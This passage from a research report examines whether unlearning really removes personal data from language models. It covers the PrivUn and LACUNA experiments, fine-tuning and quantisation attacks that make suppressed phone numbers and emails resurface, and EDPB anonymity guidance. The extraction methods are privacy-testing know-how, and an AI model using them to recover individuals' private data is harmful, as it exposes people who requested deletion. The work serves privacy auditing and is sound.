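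To find what connects the records, the researchers took the dot product of each untargeted record's gradient and the average gradient of the targeted records, then compared it with how far the untargeted record's log-probability fell. With gradient ascent, the correlation was 0.73. Similarity between internal representations predicted the fall less well (a correlation of at most 0.36), and a person's place in the network of senders and recipients did not predict it (−0.05).

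The role of gradients follows from how gradient ascent works. If ḡ is the average gradient of the targeted records' loss and η is the step size, one step moves the weights by ηḡ. The loss on another record x, with gradient gₓ, then changes by about

Δℓₓ ≈ η gₓ · ḡ

This is the researchers' association score multiplied by the step size, so a correlation is expected after one small step. The experiment shows that the correlation persists through a whole unlearning run. The questions also follow one template, which may make their gradients more alike than those of details scattered through real emails. A model could then lower its loss on the unlearning task by no longer answering questions in that form, and 50 examples would be enough to teach it to answer them again.

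A trainer can use this relationship to choose which records to unlearn. When the researchers applied gradient ascent to only the 10% of records most closely aligned with the average gradient, fine-tuning recovered 32.19% of the details, about the same as after unlearning a random half of the records.

Unlearning can also expose people who did not request deletion. If gₓ · ḡ is negative, a step that makes the targeted records less likely makes record x more likely. One email address outside the targeted set became about 42 times as probable after unlearning. Retraining can also expose other people. In the experiment described earlier, removing some addresses made others extractable. The tester should therefore score the private values of people who made no request, before and after every deletion, and investigate any that became more probable.

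### Whether unlearning reaches the stored data

To see where the models changed, *PrivUn* compares the internal representations of the original and unlearned models layer by layer. It uses centred kernel alignment, which is 1 when two sets of representations have the same structure. With NPO, the alignment stayed above 0.98 until layer 24 of 28 and then dropped. With RMU, it had already fallen to 0.83 at layer 20. *PrivUn* calls the NPO pattern shallow forgetting, in which the last layers hide information that earlier layers still carry.

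High similarity alone doesn't prove that a particular phone number is still in the model, since one person's details account for very little of a layer's activity. An experiment gives more direct evidence by testing a new method that, starting at a chosen layer, pulls the model's representations of private text back towards those it had before training on the personal data. Fine-tuning then recovered about 48% of the targeted details when the method started at layer 16, 34% at layer 20 and 49% at layer 24. At layer 20 the news score stayed at 27.70, but the recovery rate was more than twice that of the retrained model.

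*LACUNA* makes it possible to check the weights themselves, because its researchers chose in advance where the model would store the data. They continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on text about 1,200 invented people in six groups. Text about each group could update only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights, while ordinary text could update all the weights. With 1% or 2% per group, the models did not memorise enough for the test.

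The researchers then tried to make the models forget people in three of the groups and ranked the weights by how much each method had changed them. AUC here is the chance that a weight assigned to those groups ranks above one that is not. These are the results for email addresses in the smaller model:

| Method | How it chooses weights | AUC | Tokens of the addresses still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
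| AlphaEdit | Edits layers thought to store facts | 0.500 | 63.2% |
| MemFlex | Uses gradients to select parts of the network | 0.500 | 36.8% |
| SimNPO | Updates the whole model | 0.515 | 17.7% |
| OracleGrad | Knows the correct weights | 0.915 | 1.6% |

The three practical methods were barely better than chance at finding the right weights, even when they stopped the model from producing the data. After SimNPO, a variant of NPO, the model got only 1.7% of phone-number tokens right, but the AUC for finding the weights was 0.515, where 0.5 is chance. Many different changes to a network can stop it from giving an answer, and most of them don't undo the changes that stored the answer.

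*LACUNA* tested whether the data would resurface by training the unlearned models to answer questions about other people whose details they had memorised. It then prompted the models up to 200 times and counted how many of 100 supposedly forgotten people had a detail leak at least once. Many email addresses resurfaced after unlearning with AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and the fewest after OracleGrad.

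This supports the idea that changing the right weights makes forgetting last, but the same experiments also contain counterevidence. SimNPO changed weights almost indiscriminately, yet for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers it resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did. SimNPO also lowered the larger model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, and damage that severe could make any kind of recall harder. Ordinary training doesn't confine a person's details to a known 5% of the weights, so a method that relies on knowing where those details are stored may have no practical equivalent.

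*LACUNA* suggests confining sensitive data to particular weights or modules during training. Token scores might help with this, because a trainer could let high-scoring tokens update only a separate module and remove it before release. *LACUNA* did not test this use.

### Lower precision

Companies often quantise a model, which means storing its weights at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Quantisation can undo unlearning without any training. Suppose the stored values are 0.01 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.023 to 0.021. Both round to 0.02, so the quantised weight is the same as it would have been without unlearning. Trainers usually keep unlearning updates small so that the model stays useful, which makes rounding more likely to erase them.

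*PrivUn* cites earlier work that found catastrophic failures of this kind, although Hu and colleagues saw hardly any recovery of private data. The test takes few resources regardless, so the company should repeat its extraction tests at every precision at which it plans to release the model.

### What these attacks imply for token-weighted training

*PrivUn* and *LACUNA* test models that first learned the personal data in full and then went through unlearning. Neither tests a model trained with token weights from the start, so their recovery rates can't be applied directly to Surprise Masking, DuoLearn or TRAP.

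If training masks a value from the first step, no earlier version of the model has fully learned it. If the mask covered every copy, further fine-tuning should recover little more of the value than it would from a model retrained without it. Quantisation is also less of a concern, because rounding away small fine-tuning updates moves the model back towards its state before it trained on the records.

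There are two exceptions. First, if the scoring misses a copy of someone's personal data, the model trains on that copy at full strength, and further fine-tuning might make that data easier to extract. Second, penalties such as DuoLearn's act on tokens that the model has already begun to memorise, so they could leave hidden traces, as unlearning does.

A direct test would compare four models: one trained with token weights, one trained without a defence, one trained without the private data, and one that learned the data and then unlearned it. The tester would fine-tune each model on the same 50 records of other people, for the same number of epochs, and count how many private values it then output. If the token-weighted model output no more than the one trained without the private data, that would be good evidence, within the limits of this attack, that the method had prevented learning.

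### What European regulators would ask for

In the European Union, the result of such tests can affect whether data protection law applies to the model itself. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) works to make authorities apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) consistently across Europe. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. In the EDPB's view, such models can't always be considered anonymous, so authorities have to decide case by case.

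The opinion sets two conditions. The likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining them through queries, on purpose or by accident. Both conditions must hold for every person concerned, against all the means the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The opinion gives no numerical limit for "insignificant".

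This standard is stricter than most of the experiments described so far. An average extraction rate of 1% doesn't show that the risk is insignificant for the person whose number the model gives out. Output filters may reduce what users can obtain, but the assessment must also consider direct access to the model. A suppressed number that returns after fine-tuning therefore counts against a company that publishes its weights. The EDPB accepts that authorities may expect different levels of testing for a public model and one that only employees can use.

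Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks that the test covered. The opinion lists membership and attribute inference, regurgitation of training data, exfiltration, model inversion and reconstruction as examples. Ideally, a trainer's documentation would include:

- how the company chose its sources and limited personal data in each of them
- which attackers it considered and why it chose its defences
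- how the amount of training data compares with the number of weights, and what effect this has
- who tested the model, when, how and to what extent, with the results
- what risks remain, as explained to companies that deploy the model

For token scoring, the documentation would include the detector's error rates, the threshold and the results of each extraction test. If an authority can't confirm from these records that the measures worked, it may conclude that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

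The EDPB's more recent *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, a draft from July 2026, come closer to a technical test. They confirm that the likelihood of identifying someone need not be zero for data to be anonymous. But if some people in a dataset remain identifiable and the company doesn't handle their data separately, the whole dataset counts as personal data. The consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026, according to Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping and Blockchain*.

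The draft also describes a test of whether an inference about someone depends on that person's data. The company compares what it can infer from two versions of the anonymised data, one made with the person's records and one without. If the inference works only with the first version, it depends on those records. The equivalent test for a model is to compare it with one retrained without the person's data, and differential privacy puts a mathematical bound on the same difference. Retraining once for each person would be far too expensive, so a trainer would have to rely on held-out people, canaries and a few retrained models. These give estimates for groups but leave some doubt about any one person.

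A company can still lawfully use a model that fails the anonymity test if it complies with the GDPR, which includes having a legal basis and respecting people's rights. The EDPB notes that safeguards that fall short of anonymity can still support a company's case that its processing is necessary for a legitimate interest. The EDPB draft also recommends repeating the assessment periodically, because attacks improve and more outside information becomes available.
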